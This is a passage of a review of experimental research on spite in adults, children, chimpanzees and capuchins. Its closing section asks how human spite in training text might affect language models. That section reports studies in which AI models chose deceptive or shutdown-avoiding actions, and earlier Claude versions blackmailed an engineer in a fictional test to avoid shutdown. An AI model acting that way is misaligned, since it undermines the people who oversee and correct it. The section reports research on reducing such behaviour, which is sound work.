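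Even this modest result is not clear evidence of bias against outsiders, because the comparison is with experiments that had no groups. With the same controls, players destroyed about 3 points more when facing a member of their own group than when there were no groups. The gap between outsiders and insiders is therefore only about 2 points, smaller than the standard error of either estimate. The 3-point increase could easily be chance. If it is real, dividing people into groups may make them more competitive with everyone, or researchers may tend to study groups in places where people are already more destructive.

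If people mainly favored their own group, they should have destroyed less money belonging to its members than to strangers with no group label, and on average they did not. But in a game where the only choice is whether to do harm, the one way to show favor is to hold back. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Gangadharan and colleagues (2019) that did find such restraint. Poorer players tended to burn richer players' money, but they burned much less of the money of equally poor players from their own group when the experimenters emphasized what they had in common.

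The averages also combine ethnic groups with groups invented for the experiment, and people whose peers set a destructive example with people whose peers did not. The meta-analysis has only 33 treatments with outsiders as targets, too few to separate these cases. The average bias can therefore be small even if hostility is strong in a few places, such as eastern Slovakia when peers are destructive, and almost absent between invented groups.

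## When does spite appear in children, and do other primates show it?

Adolescents and adults have had years to learn whom they may harm and when, so researchers study young children to find out whether spite appears before a sense of fairness. They study other primates to find out whether spite is older than the human species.

### Three choices about sweets

Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008), in *Egalitarianism in Young Children*, had Swiss children aged 3 to 8 divide sweets between themselves and an absent child. The children made three choices, each between one sweet apiece and an unequal split.

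| Choice | Unequal split (chooser, other child) | Selfish child | Inequity-averse child | Spiteful child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 1, 0 | Indifferent | Equal | Unequal |
| Envy | 1, 2 | Indifferent | Equal | Equal |
| Sharing | 2, 0 | Unequal | Equal if beta is above 0.5 | Unequal |

No single choice shows that a child is spiteful. Even making the spiteful choice all three times is weak evidence, because a selfish child who chose at random when indifferent would do the same one time in four.

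Children of 3 and 4 mostly chose what was best for themselves, while children of 7 and 8 divided sweets more evenly. Older children also paid more attention to whether the other child belonged to their own group. A later reanalysis found a miscoded variable, but correcting it did not change the main conclusions. Fehr, Glätzle-Rützler and Sutter (2013) gave similar choices to older children and adolescents and found that spite became much less common with age.

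Children seem to develop the wish not to fall behind between about ages 3 and 6. *The effects of intergroup competition on prosocial behaviors in young children* reports the envy choice for 250 children who had just taken part in a group competition. Children aged 2.5 to 3.5 chose equality 52 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, while those aged 5.5 to 6.5 chose it 67 percent of the time. Winning or losing the competition made no significant difference.

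Pleasure at another's misfortune, a related feeling, may appear earlier. In *There is no joy like malicious joy* (2014), Shamay-Tsoory, Kirshenbaum and Bauminger-Zviely report signs of it in children as young as 24 months, when a situation that had favored another child ended. But the toddlers may have felt relief instead, because they had been losing out.

### Being behind and being ahead

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children of the same sex and similar age sat facing each other. An experimenter put treats on two trays, and one child could pull a green handle to deliver them or a red handle to drop them into a bowl, so neither child got any. Half of the 16 offers were equal, with one treat each. In the other half,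 some of the deciding children were offered one treat while their partner was offered four, and the rest were offered four while their partner was offered one. The experimenters counted children as averse to inequality if they refused unequal offers more often than equal ones.

Children in all seven societies came to refuse the smaller share, by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada and by about 10 in Mexico. Children refused the larger share only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and began doing so several years later. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on their own norms, but Blake and colleagues had no direct evidence of this.

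Refusing to be ahead takes a larger sacrifice than refusing to be behind. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a child who turns down one treat to deny the partner four must have an alpha above 0.33, while a child who turns down four treats to deny the partner one must have a beta above 1.33. Few adults would do the latter, so the game could easily miss children who mildly dislike being ahead.

In *Egalitarian preferences in young children depend on the genders*, van Wingerden, Oberließen and Kalenscher (2024) analyzed the choices of 279 German children aged 3 to 8, who could always pick an equal split of one sticker each and sometimes gave up nothing by picking it. Alpha, the dislike of having less than the other child, rose between ages 3–4 and 5–6, and beta, the dislike of having more, rose only between 5–6 and 7–8. Dislike of being behind therefore seems to come first even when neither kind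 of fairness requires a large sacrifice.

These results leave open whether young children enjoy being ahead. A child who accepts four treats against one may like the gap or may not care about the partner's share. Blake and colleagues suggest that refusing to be behind could reflect an early, self-centered sense of fairness or a way of keeping up with potential rivals. Rivalry might explain why this refusal appeared late in Mexico, where the children came from a small Maya community and mostly knew each other.

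### Harming a peer on purpose

A child who refuses one treat when a partner gets four may just be upset. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) found that children aged 4 to 9 refused some of the smaller offers even without a partner, though they refused more when there was one.

In *Children reject inequity out of spite*, McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken (2014) tested children of the same ages, as well as adults, in two situations to separate frustration from a wish to deprive the partner. Yale Daily News describes the situations with Skittles. In one, the child could accept one Skittle while the partner got four, or refuse and leave both with nothing. In the other, the partner had already received four, and the child could only take or refuse one. Children refused more often when refusing deprived the partner of the four Skittles, but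 adults did not.

McAuliffe and colleagues concluded that the children acted from spite. Their design gives good evidence against frustration, which should have led to as many refusals in both situations, but it does not rule out inequity aversion. For a child with a positive alpha, refusing in the first situation closes a gap of three Skittles, while refusing in the second widens it to four. Inequity-averse and spiteful children would therefore behave the same way, just as inequity-averse and spiteful adults would both refuse low ultimatum offers.

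To rule out inequity aversion, an experimenter has to let the child choose between equality and being ahead. Sheskin, Bloom and Wynn (2013) did this with children aged 5 to 10 in *Anti-equality*. Yale Daily News reports that in one choice, the child could either give both children eight tokens or take seven and leave the other child with none. A child who picks the second option gives up one token to deprive the other of eight, which requires a beta below −0.14. Children of 5 and 6 were willing to give up tokens to put another child below them. This tendency weakened significantly with age, although children at every age tested would give up tokens for equality.

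This is the best evidence of spite in young children, because nobody had harmed them and they could have had an equal split. But they gave up only 0.125 tokens for each one they took away, while adults in the Rennes experiment gave up 0.2. A child with a beta of −0.2 would take the seven tokens but would not burn money at the Rennes rate. Young children may also have treated the choice as a game to win, without thinking much about how the loser would feel.

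Van Wingerden and colleagues found something similar at the same ages. Their estimate of beta for children of 5 and 6 was significantly below the average for the whole sample. They also report that boys of 7 and 8 were spiteful towards other boys, though not towards girls. This result is much less secure, because it rests on 17 pairs and each boy made each choice only once. They found the effect especially when choosing equality meant getting fewer stickers, but a boy who takes two stickers and leaves the other boy none, instead of one each, may only want more stickers. When equality did not reduce their own share, boys of all ages combined chose it 48 percent of the time with another boy and 58 percent with a girl. Boys who were indifferent would choose it about half the time.

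In North America, children begin to refuse a larger share at about 8, which suggests that the wish to be ahead fades because they learn norms of equality and start to apply them to themselves. They may also learn to avoid looking unfair, since the partner in the inequity game sits opposite them. If that is the main reason, some of the early spite would survive in people who have learned to hide it. This would fit with the fact that, in some experiments, adults burned money more often when they could conceal it, but nobody has followed the same children into adulthood to check.

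### The biologists' definition

Whether animals can be spiteful depends partly on how spite is defined. The psychological definition used so far depends on the motive, while the biological one considers only the harm to actor and victim. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes that harm as a loss of lifetime fitness, roughly the number of offspring an individual leaves.

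Natural selection can favor such behavior if it helps the actor's relatives by harming individuals who compete with them. In Hamilton's theory, an act that costs the actor c and the victim d can spread when

r < −c/d

Here r is the actor's relatedness to the victim, measured so that an average member of the population scores zero. The victim must therefore be less related to the actor than average. If N unrelated individuals all compete with one another, r is −1/(N − 1), because the average includes the actor. Selection would then favor paying 1 to destroy 5 only in a population of five or fewer.

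Clear examples of spite in animals are extremely rare. Harming others is seldom the best way to help one's relatives, and an observer can hardly ever prove that an animal gained nothing later from the harm it did. For example, driving off a rival may leave the animal more food.

An act can be spiteful under one definition but not the other. A child who gives up a token to have more than a playmate is spiteful in the psychological sense. If having more brings the child lasting advantages, the act is selfish in the evolutionary sense, like the punishment of cooperators in models where the punisher benefits in the long run. Conversely, an organism with no feelings could be spiteful in the evolutionary sense.

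### Chimpanzees and the collapsing table

In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (2007), Jensen, Call and Tomasello reported two studies of motive in captive chimpanzees, with 13 animals in the first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In some ways, chimps found to behave better than humans*, the chimpanzees sat in facing cages three feet apart, with food on a table between them. One chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse the table so that neither could eat.

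The rates below come from Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* and *Simian crime and punishment*, a blog post by the science writer Christine Kenneally.

| What was happening | How often the chimpanzee collapsed the table |
|---|---|
| It was eating from the table itself | Almost never |
| It could see the food, but nobody could reach it | About 30% |
| Another chimpanzee was eating food that it could not reach | About 30% |
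| Another chimpanzee had pulled the food out of its reach | About 50% |

The second row measures frustration, since collapsing the table harmed nobody. Seeing another chimpanzee eat did not raise the rate of collapse, but theft did. Jensen and colleagues therefore called the chimpanzees vengeful, because they retaliated against an animal that had harmed them, but not spiteful, because they were indifferent to merely having less. In the third situation, the chimpanzee had already lost the food, so collapsing the table took only a pull on a rope. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, any chimpanzee with a positive alpha should have pulled it.

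The experiment counts against a simple wish for others to have less, because a chimpanzee with that wish would have collapsed the table more often when another was eating. It is less informative about the wish to be ahead. Collapsing the table leaves both animals with nothing, so a chimpanzee could not get ahead by doing it, just as a responder cannot get ahead by refusing an ultimatum offer.

Two more experiments found indifference. In an earlier study described in the Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006), chimpanzees could pull a rope to send food to a neighbor or to an empty room, and got none themselves either way. They were neither altruistic nor spiteful. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees were as likely to act when doing so stopped another chimpanzee from getting food as when it helped, and that they soon lost interest in the task when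 they gained nothing from it.

The chimpanzee samples are small. If 9 percent of chimpanzees were spiteful, as in the German panel, a group of 13 would include no spiteful animal about three times in ten. Jensen's experiments also drew repeatedly on the same colony in Leipzig, so their samples are not independent.

### Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game

*Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007) tested 11 chimpanzees with raisins. The proposer chose between two trays and pulled one halfway to the cages. The responder could accept by pulling it the rest of the way, or refuse by leaving it alone for a minute. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder, and the split on the other varied.

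| Other tray (proposer, responder) | Proposers who chose 8, 2 | Refusals of 8, 2 | Refusals of the other tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| 2, 8 | 87% | 7% | 0% |
| 8, 2 | No real choice | 11% | No real choice |
| 10, 0 | 54% | 14% | 44% |

Human responders refuse an offer of 8 and 2 most often when the proposer could have offered an equal split. The chimpanzees refused it least often in that case, though the differences were not significant. They also showed little sign of anger, with displays or tantrums in under 2 percent of trials. In the earlier study, the same animals had reacted this way 40 percent of the time when their food was taken.

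The offers of nothing are the most relevant to spite. A chimpanzee offered no raisins could deprive the proposer of ten by not pulling, without losing anything itself, yet chimpanzees accepted these offers more than half the time. This is partly because they find it hard not to pull. In control trials where pulling brought them no food, they held back about 64 percent of the time. Some of the acceptances were probably failures of self-control, but there is no sign that any chimpanzee refused in order to deprive the proposer.

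Proctor and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game*, challenged the conclusion that chimpanzees are insensitive to fairness. Proposers chose between two tokens, one for an equal split and one for a split in their own favor. The partner had to cooperate before the token could be exchanged for food. Proposers chose the equal token more often when they needed the partner's cooperation than when the partner was passive, as did young children who played the same game. This suggests that chimpanzees can take a partner's power into account. But the responders did not refuse the offers, so the experiment is no evidence that chimpanzees will give up food to make another worse off.

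In *Theft in an ultimatum game*, Kaiser, Jensen and colleagues (2012) added to the game the one thing that had made chimpanzees vengeful, which was theft. Proposers could steal from the responder's portion, and both chimpanzees and bonobos did so consistently. Responders still accepted whatever was left as long as it was more than nothing. Chimpanzees had earlier collapsed the table on a thief when they had no food left to lose, but here they would have lost their own share by taking revenge.

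Some evidence suggests that chimpanzees mind getting a worse reward than a partner. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review, cites studies in which they refused to take part in a task when this happened. But refusing does not reduce the partner's reward, so this behavior resembles refusals in the impunity game and does not meet the definition of spite. The wish to see wrongdoers suffer may be more widely shared. *Vengeance is sweet and expensive* (2017), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, reports that both six-year-old children and chimpanzees made an effort to watch the punishment of someone who had behaved antisocially.

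### Capuchins

Capuchin monkeys, which are much more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are, seem to object to inequality itself. Leimgruber and colleagues (2016), in *Capuchin monkeys punish those who have more*, let monkeys collapse a partner's food table. The monkeys did so when the partner had gained the food, whether or not the partner had caused the unequal division. Leimgruber and colleagues concluded from a version without a partner that frustration was not the cause.

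Jensen and colleagues looked for this result in chimpanzees and did not find it. If both findings are right, the tendency cannot simply have grown stronger along the line that led to humans. It may have arisen separately in capuchins and people, or chimpanzees may have lost it. The difference may also come from the two teams' different procedures. The capuchins always had less than the partner whose table they collapsed, so they may have wanted to close the gap, as inequity-averse people do. Unlike Sheskin's five-year-olds, they had no chance to give up part of their own reward to get more than a partner who would otherwise have had the same amount.

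## Do the findings survive higher stakes, other methods and the presence of an experimenter?

The children and monkeys in these studies played for sweets and food, and most of the adults played for stakes worth little more. People who give up 20 cents to hurt a stranger might not give up a month's pay. Their choices may also depend on how the experimenter asks, who sees the answer and whether they have anything else to do in the experiment.

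### Months of income

Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the size of the sum makes no difference to a refusal. A responder offered a share s, smaller than half, of a sum S gets

S · [s − α(1 − 2s)]

from accepting and nothing from refusing. A larger S makes this number bigger but never changes its sign, so someone who refuses 2 out of 10 should also refuse 2,000 out of 10,000. Levine's formula has the same property.

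Economists have tested the effect of higher stakes in poorer countries, where they can afford sums that are large for the players. Lisa Cameron (1999) had people in Indonesia divide sums worth up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. Responders were more willing to accept a given share when the sum was larger. Proposers hardly changed their offers, though, so responders got few low offers to refuse.

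Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran an ultimatum game in northeast India, designed so that proposers often made low offers. They raised the stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, several months' pay. Responders refused the same share less often as the stakes grew, and at 20,000 rupees almost nobody refused.

A meta-analysis by Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) found that larger stakes hardly changed what proposers offered in ultimatum games. It covers offers but not refusals, so it doesn't contradict the Indian result.

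Refusals may fall as the stakes rise because people place a fixed value on hitting back, so their anger or spite has a limit. For example, accepting a 20 percent offer is worth 0.08 · S to a responder with an alpha of 0.2. If that responder also values the act of refusing at $1, they refuse when the sum S is below $12.50 and accept when it is above.

Whether money burning survives higher stakes may depend on why people burn. In Jeon and Mago's formula, a is the pleasure of the act itself and b is pleasure that grows with the damage. When each unit spent destroys five, a player burns if a + 5bc is larger than the cost c. Someone with a b above 0.2 therefore burns at any scale, while someone with a b of zero and an a of 50 cents burns only when it costs less than 50 cents. The two behave alike in most burning games because the sums are small. The Czech students, for example, had about half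 an hour's pay at stake. The ultimatum results suggest that many burners would stop if burning cost a week's wages, but that is a guess from a different game.

More is known about the effect of replacing imaginary money with small real sums. Jeon and Mago report that Masclet and Rebière (2023) found it changed behavior only slightly. This is some reassurance about the German surveys of preferences and football fans, which paid only a few participants for their choices, but it is not evidence about large sums.

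### Asking in advance, online or in a village

Karakostas and colleagues estimated how much an experiment's method matters, holding its other features constant. The table gives the differences in percentage points. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Feature | Decisions to destroy, all games | Share of maximum destroyed, all games | Decisions to destroy, burning games | Share of maximum destroyed, burning games |
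|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy method instead of direct choices | (+6) | +9 | (+2) | +11 |
| Online instead of laboratory | (+8) | +13 | +17 | +13 |
| Field instead of laboratory | +15 | +15 | +20 | +9 |
| Published instead of unpublished | (−3) | −8 | −6 | −11 |
| Money given instead of earned | +11 | (−1) | (+6) | (−2) |
| Different people in each treatment instead of the same people | (−1) | (+5) | +12 | (+8) |

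Under the strategy method, only one of a player's answers counts, so each harmful answer is less likely to cost anything or hurt anyone, which may be why players destroy more. In the burning games, they destroyed larger amounts but not clearly more often, so the method should matter less in experiments like the Czech one, where players could only burn a fixed sum or nothing.

Brandts and Charness (2011) collected 29 comparisons of the strategy method with direct choices. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine were mixed. They found no case in which a treatment effect appeared under the strategy method and disappeared with direct choices. People tended to punish less under the strategy method, perhaps because imagining an insult angers them less than receiving one. This conflicts with the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, in which responders refused more ultimatum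 offers under the strategy method. Brandts and Charness have the better evidence, because they looked at studies that had tried both methods, whereas a meta-analysis compares experiments that also differ in other ways.

People burn money at higher rates outside the laboratory, contrary to the common suspicion that artificial conditions make students nastier than people elsewhere. Sanjaya (2023) found the same field effect in a smaller meta-analysis of burning games, but probably drew on many of the same studies. Karakostas and colleagues take the higher field rates as support for laboratory findings, and the rates do suggest that laboratory studies don't exaggerate how many people will burn money in a game. But villagers in a field experiment are still playing a game that a researcher introduced. Researchers also tend to choose field sites with scarcity or a history of conflict, which may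 account for some of the difference between field and laboratory.

### Do journals prefer nastiness?

Karakostas and colleagues found that published studies report less destruction than unpublished ones, the opposite of what would happen if journals preferred striking results. The gap is widest in the raw averages for joy-of-destruction games, where players destroyed money in 30 percent of decisions in published studies and 42 percent in unpublished ones.

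The size of this effect is uncertain. Only 18 of the 95 studies were unpublished, and the result is weaker if papers published in a journal after the 2020 search still count as unpublished. But there is no sign that selective publication has inflated the average rate.

This test covers the level of destruction, not differences between treatments. A paper on money burning usually gets published because something raised or lowered the rate, such as secrecy, a rival group or an unfair wage. Journals could therefore exaggerate these effects even if they report the average rate fairly. Last-place aversion, which later experimenters had trouble reproducing, shows that the problem can occur in this field.

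### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Daniel Zizzo (2010) pointed out that participants look for cues about how they ought to behave. If the only thing they can do is destroy someone's money, they may conclude that the experimenter expects them to. Dictator games may encourage giving in the same way, because giving is the only thing participants can do. John List (2007) found that far fewer dictators gave money when they could also take some.

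According to Zizzo, such cues are most problematic when they push people toward the result the experimenter is looking for. In a burning game, they might push either way. Players may destroy money because the button is there, or hold back because a researcher will see what they did. In the table above, people who faced several versions of a burning game destroyed less often than people who saw only one. Karakostas and colleagues suggest that those who saw several versions worked out that the study was about norms and behaved better.

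De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tried to measure how much participants change their choices in response to what they think researchers want. They told some participants that the researchers hoped for one choice, and others that they hoped for the opposite. Most experimenters try to hide their hopes, so the responses should set an upper limit on this effect in ordinary experiments. Across 11 standard tasks, the limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

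If a shift of that size applied to money burning, it would matter more for low rates than for high ones. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no choice is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. At a burning rate of 25 percent, 0.13 standard deviations is about 6 percentage points, so demand could explain only a small part of the burning. In the experiments by Bauer and colleagues, 4 percent of those deciding alone chose to destroy. At that rate, the same shift is about 2.5 points, more than half of the total. The calculation is rough because de Quidt and colleagues did not test a burning game.

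Direct pressure has a much larger effect: in burning games, people destroyed money about 23 percentage points more often when an authority pressed them to. Karakostas and colleagues attribute this estimate to a single study, Karakostas and Zizzo (2016). Offering people the option to destroy money is a much weaker cue than telling them to do it, but the result shows that many people will harm a stranger to please whoever is in charge.

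Players may also destroy money out of boredom, but Karakostas and colleagues report that Sadrieh and Schröder (2016) tried to control for this in a very simple game and still found destruction.

### Who sees the choice?

The experimenter's presence may hide spite, especially in field experiments. *Three Essays on Environment and Development* (Vorlaufer, 2018) gives three reasons: researchers often seem richer and more important than the participants, they work in borrowed rooms, and they may have to write down the answers of people who cannot read. Cilliers and colleagues (2015) found that people in an experiment in Sierra Leone behaved more generously when a white foreigner was present.

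Vorlaufer ran a joy-of-destruction game in 12 villages in northeastern Namibia. Each player had 20 points, worth about $1.50, and could pay 2 points to destroy 10 of a partner's. Players decided in a private booth and never learned who their partner was. The game had three versions, which differed in what the experimenter could find out. Jeon and Mago report the destruction rates.

| What the experimenter could find out | Procedure | Players who destroyed |
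|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any individual | Player locked the decision in a box, using a key drawn at random | 19.4% |
| Each person's choice, but only afterwards | The same boxes, with an identity number on the envelope | 29.8% |
| Each person's choice, face to face | Player called an assistant, who wrote it down | 15.8% |

People destroyed most in the second version. If they had held back because the experimenter might identify them, they would have destroyed most when nobody could. With roughly 80 people in each group, the 10-point gap between the first two versions could easily be chance, and the gap of under 4 points between the first and the last means little. The 14-point gap between the last two is about twice its standard error.

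In the dissertation, Vorlaufer concluded that people are significantly less destructive when they have to tell the experimenter their decisions. The journal version, *Effects of double-anonymity on pro- and anti-social behavior* (2019), is more cautious because the difference was significant in only one of the two comparisons. It still advises researchers to let people decide in private. The experiment suggests that complete secrecy from the researcher is unnecessary, and that field studies in which an assistant records the answers may understate destruction.

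### Something else to do

Among design changes, those to the description of the game or its surroundings have the largest effects. In *How to prevent destruction*, Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer (2022) used a four-player game. They found substantial destruction when they presented it like earlier destruction games and gave players nothing else to do. Destruction fell almost to zero when they added a parallel activity and described the money as jointly owned. Jeon and Mago report that each change alone also reduced destruction.

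According to Jeon and Mago, destroying in this game cost the player as much as it cost each of the others, so a player who destroyed gained no lead over anyone. No alpha or beta in the Fehr-Schmidt formula could make destroying worthwhile. The destruction in the original version must have come from another motive, such as boredom, fear of the others or a wish to harm them for its own sake. A strong wish to harm should have led players to destroy even when the same payoffs were described differently.

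This doesn't prove that the original version created the spite. Calling the money common property also implies what players ought to do with it, so the label may have suppressed a real inclination to harm others. An empty screen, in turn, may encourage a weak inclination. At Rennes, however, describing the same payoffs differently changed who was harmed but not the rate of harm.

### Which results hold up?

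The rate of burning depends heavily on the design of the experiment, even when the price is the same. When players could pay 1 to destroy 5, the rate ranged from 10 percent in Abbink and Herrmann's open treatment to 29.8 percent in one version of Vorlaufer's game. But some people paid to destroy in every version of both experiments.

Differences within one experiment are more robust, because everyone in it gets the same cues and instructions. People who expect others to harm them do more harm themselves in every experiment that measured expectations, including those with Czech students and Namibian herders. People refuse low ultimatum offers more often than high ones at all ordinary stakes.

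Abbink and Sadrieh found that destruction jumped in the final round, when victims could no longer retaliate, but Karakostas and colleagues found no such effect in the 16 papers with data for each round. Fear of revenge may still restrain people, since destruction is more common in one-shot games, but the final-round jump is no longer good evidence of this.

### Outside the game

Few researchers have checked whether people who burn money in a game harm others in daily life. Most of the evidence compares places. Jeon and Mago describe a study of Ethiopian farmers by Kebede and Zizzo (2015), who found that more money burning was associated with less adoption of new farming methods. Farmers may avoid getting ahead if they expect their neighbors to resent it. But causation could also run the other way, if missing out on new methods makes people more resentful.

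A study by Nigus and colleagues (2023), also in Jeon and Mago's review, found more destruction in areas with better access to markets, particularly where religious norms and community punishment were weak. But in the ultimatum game, people in societies that relied more on markets made more generous offers. Market access may affect generosity and harm differently, or the places may differ in ways that nobody measured.

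*Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013) offers a better comparison, because the amount of grazing in the two areas it studied depended on natural conditions that the herders had not chosen. Herders on the poorer land destroyed money more often, but this doesn't show that those who destroyed money also treated their neighbors worse.

The same herders also played a public goods game. Jeon and Mago report that 16 percent of those who destroyed money contributed more than the median to the common fund, and cite this as a sign that one person can be both generous and destructive. But if the two choices were unrelated, up to half of the destroyers should have contributed more than the median, depending on how many people gave exactly that amount. The low figure suggests that people who harm others in one game also tend to help less in another.

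Jeon and Mago go further, using the effect of a parallel activity to explain why job programs reduce arrests for violent crime. Boredom may contribute to both money burning and violent crime, but a job also brings income, supervision and less time on the street. A stronger test would follow people who burn money in an experiment and see whether they damage property or sabotage colleagues more often than people who don't.

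## What does this evidence say about the spite in text that language models learn from?

Money burning and the other games are evidence only about how people act, and nobody has measured how much spite there is in the text that language models learn from. These models, the programs behind AI chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. If people are sometimes spiteful, their writing may be too, and a model trained on it may learn to be spiteful. For that to happen, someone has to write about the spiteful act, developers have to keep the page in the training text, and the model has to learn something from it that affects its own answers.

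### From acts to written accounts

The laboratory rates are a poor guide to how much spite appears in text, partly because burning games give every player a chance to destroy a stranger's money, which people rarely get in ordinary life. Players destroy money in about 30 percent of decisions, but many of those who did so acted out of fear or revenge. By stricter counts, 1.7 percent of the Czech students and 9 percent of the German adults were spiteful. Those are percentages of people, though, and even spiteful people do most things for other reasons.

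Writers also choose what to write about. Suppose a share p of all acts are spiteful, and people write about a spiteful act w times as often as about any other act. The share of accounts that describe spite is then

pw/(pw + 1 − p)

If 5 percent of acts were spiteful and people wrote about each of them ten times as often as about other acts, about 34 percent of the accounts would be about spite (0.5 out of 1.45). These numbers are invented, as are the figures in the table.

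| Spiteful share of acts | Share of accounts if people write about spite a tenth as often | Equally often | Ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 15% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 34% |
| 9% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The answer changes by a factor of at least 50 across a row, but by at most six down a column. Better estimates of how many people are spiteful would therefore hardly narrow down the share in text while w is unknown.

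The amount of spite in this text could plausibly be large or small. People may write more about feuds than about ordinary days at work because feuds make better stories. But in some experiments people burned more money when they could hide it, and victims can't report spite that was hidden from them.

Written accounts also distort motives. People who write about their own quarrels have good reason to present themselves well, and victims may call an act spiteful when the other person was careless or hitting back. A corpus may therefore contain too few confessions of spite and too many accusations. Novelists invent spiteful acts and often show other characters disapproving, so a model can learn from the same page both what spite looks like and that people condemn it.

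### Whose words

An experimenter counts each participant once, but a corpus contains more words from people who write more. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, report that 3.1 percent of active Reddit accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. A comment counted as severely toxic if a classifier expected nine in ten readers to find it hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. Including their harmless comments, those accounts wrote a third of everything on the site, on average about 16 times as much per account as the others.

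This does not mean that a third of the text was toxic. Part of the pattern arises simply because people who write thousands of comments have more chances to write a toxic one. The share of accounts counted as toxic also depends on the definition, and rises to 33 percent if a comment counts as toxic when the classifier predicts that only half of readers would object. Toxic comments are often replies to other toxic comments, so much of this hostility is probably retaliation.

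Americans surveyed by Lee and colleagues guessed that about four in ten accounts had posted something severely toxic. They were nearly right about how much these accounts wrote in total, but attributed it to far too many people. A language model could make the same error, because its training text usually doesn't show which comments come from the same person.

Some societies also write more of the text than others. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) attributes the Western slant of web text to lower rates of literacy and internet use elsewhere. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers on psychological tests with those of people around the world. The models' answers were most like those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and the similarity fell strongly with cultural distance from those societies (a correlation of −0.70).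 The text may not be the only cause, because developers train models further after they learn from it.

Antisocial punishment was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, the three English-speaking cities among the sixteen that Herrmann and colleagues studied. A corpus dominated by English therefore probably contains less resentment of cooperators than text from a representative sample of the world's people would. The same may not be true of other kinds of spite, because players across all the games in the meta-analysis by Karakostas and colleagues destroyed money more often in Europe than in Asia and the Pacific.

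### What filters keep

Developers usually remove duplicates, spam and pages containing blocklisted words from web text before training on it. To see what harmful material remains, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had a language model sort a million pages each from Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered copy of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, which are filtered collections. The researchers distinguished pages that promote a harm from pages that discuss it neutrally, such as news reports.

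| Source | Pages that promote hate or violence | Pages that discuss it neutrally |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Neutral pages outnumber pages that promote hate or violence by between 6 and 12 to one. This is the closest thing to evidence that text reports cruelty more often than it endorses it. The filters sharply cut sexual content but did not lower the share of pages that promote hate or violence. They also removed many shopping pages, so news and reports of violence made up a larger share of the pages that remained.

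In a test against human judges, the sorting method missed about four in ten of the pages that promoted hate or violence, and about a quarter of the pages it flagged were flagged wrongly. Mendu and colleagues attribute these errors mostly to pages that only report a hateful incident. They looked only at English text and had no category for spite. A calm account of how someone ruined a neighbor's garden contains no slur and no call to violence, so it would probably be classed as safe and also pass a blocklist. The amount of everyday spite that survives filtering is therefore unknown.

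### What a model learns from the text

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and to do this well it must be able to continue both the lines of a spiteful character and those of a narrator who disapproves. Developers then train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. For users, it matters whether the spite in the pretraining text affects the assistant.

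The closest experiment concerns text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a model that differed only in what their corpus contained about AI systems. One version had almost no such text. Two others had extra documents, about 1 percent of the corpus, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI, described situations to it, and offered it two actions in each. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers would want, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

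| Text about AI in the corpus | Misaligned choices, questions that the extra documents covered | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A small share of the text changed the answers a great deal, but mainly in the good direction. The stories about bad AIs had no effect on questions they did not cover. The good documents improved answers to both the questions they covered and those they did not. This is some reassurance that the model had not just memorized answers, which was a concern because Tice and colleagues had written about 2,800 documents for each question covered. The models were far smaller than leading commercial ones, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written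 options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a similar account of its own products. In a fictional test, some earlier versions of Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned to expect of AIs from text such as science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Further training on documents about the company's principles and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers did not trace the behavior to particular texts, so the role of science fiction is an inference. Blackmail to avoid a shutdown also isn't spite, because it serves a purpose.

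Both teams changed what a model read about AIs and then tested how it behaved as an AI. Text about spiteful people may have much less effect, because a model can learn that people are sometimes spiteful and that assistants aren't. To find out, researchers would have to train models on corpora that differ only in how much human spite they contain. Having a finished chatbot play a money-burning game would not be enough, because its choices would reflect all its training, not just the text about spite.

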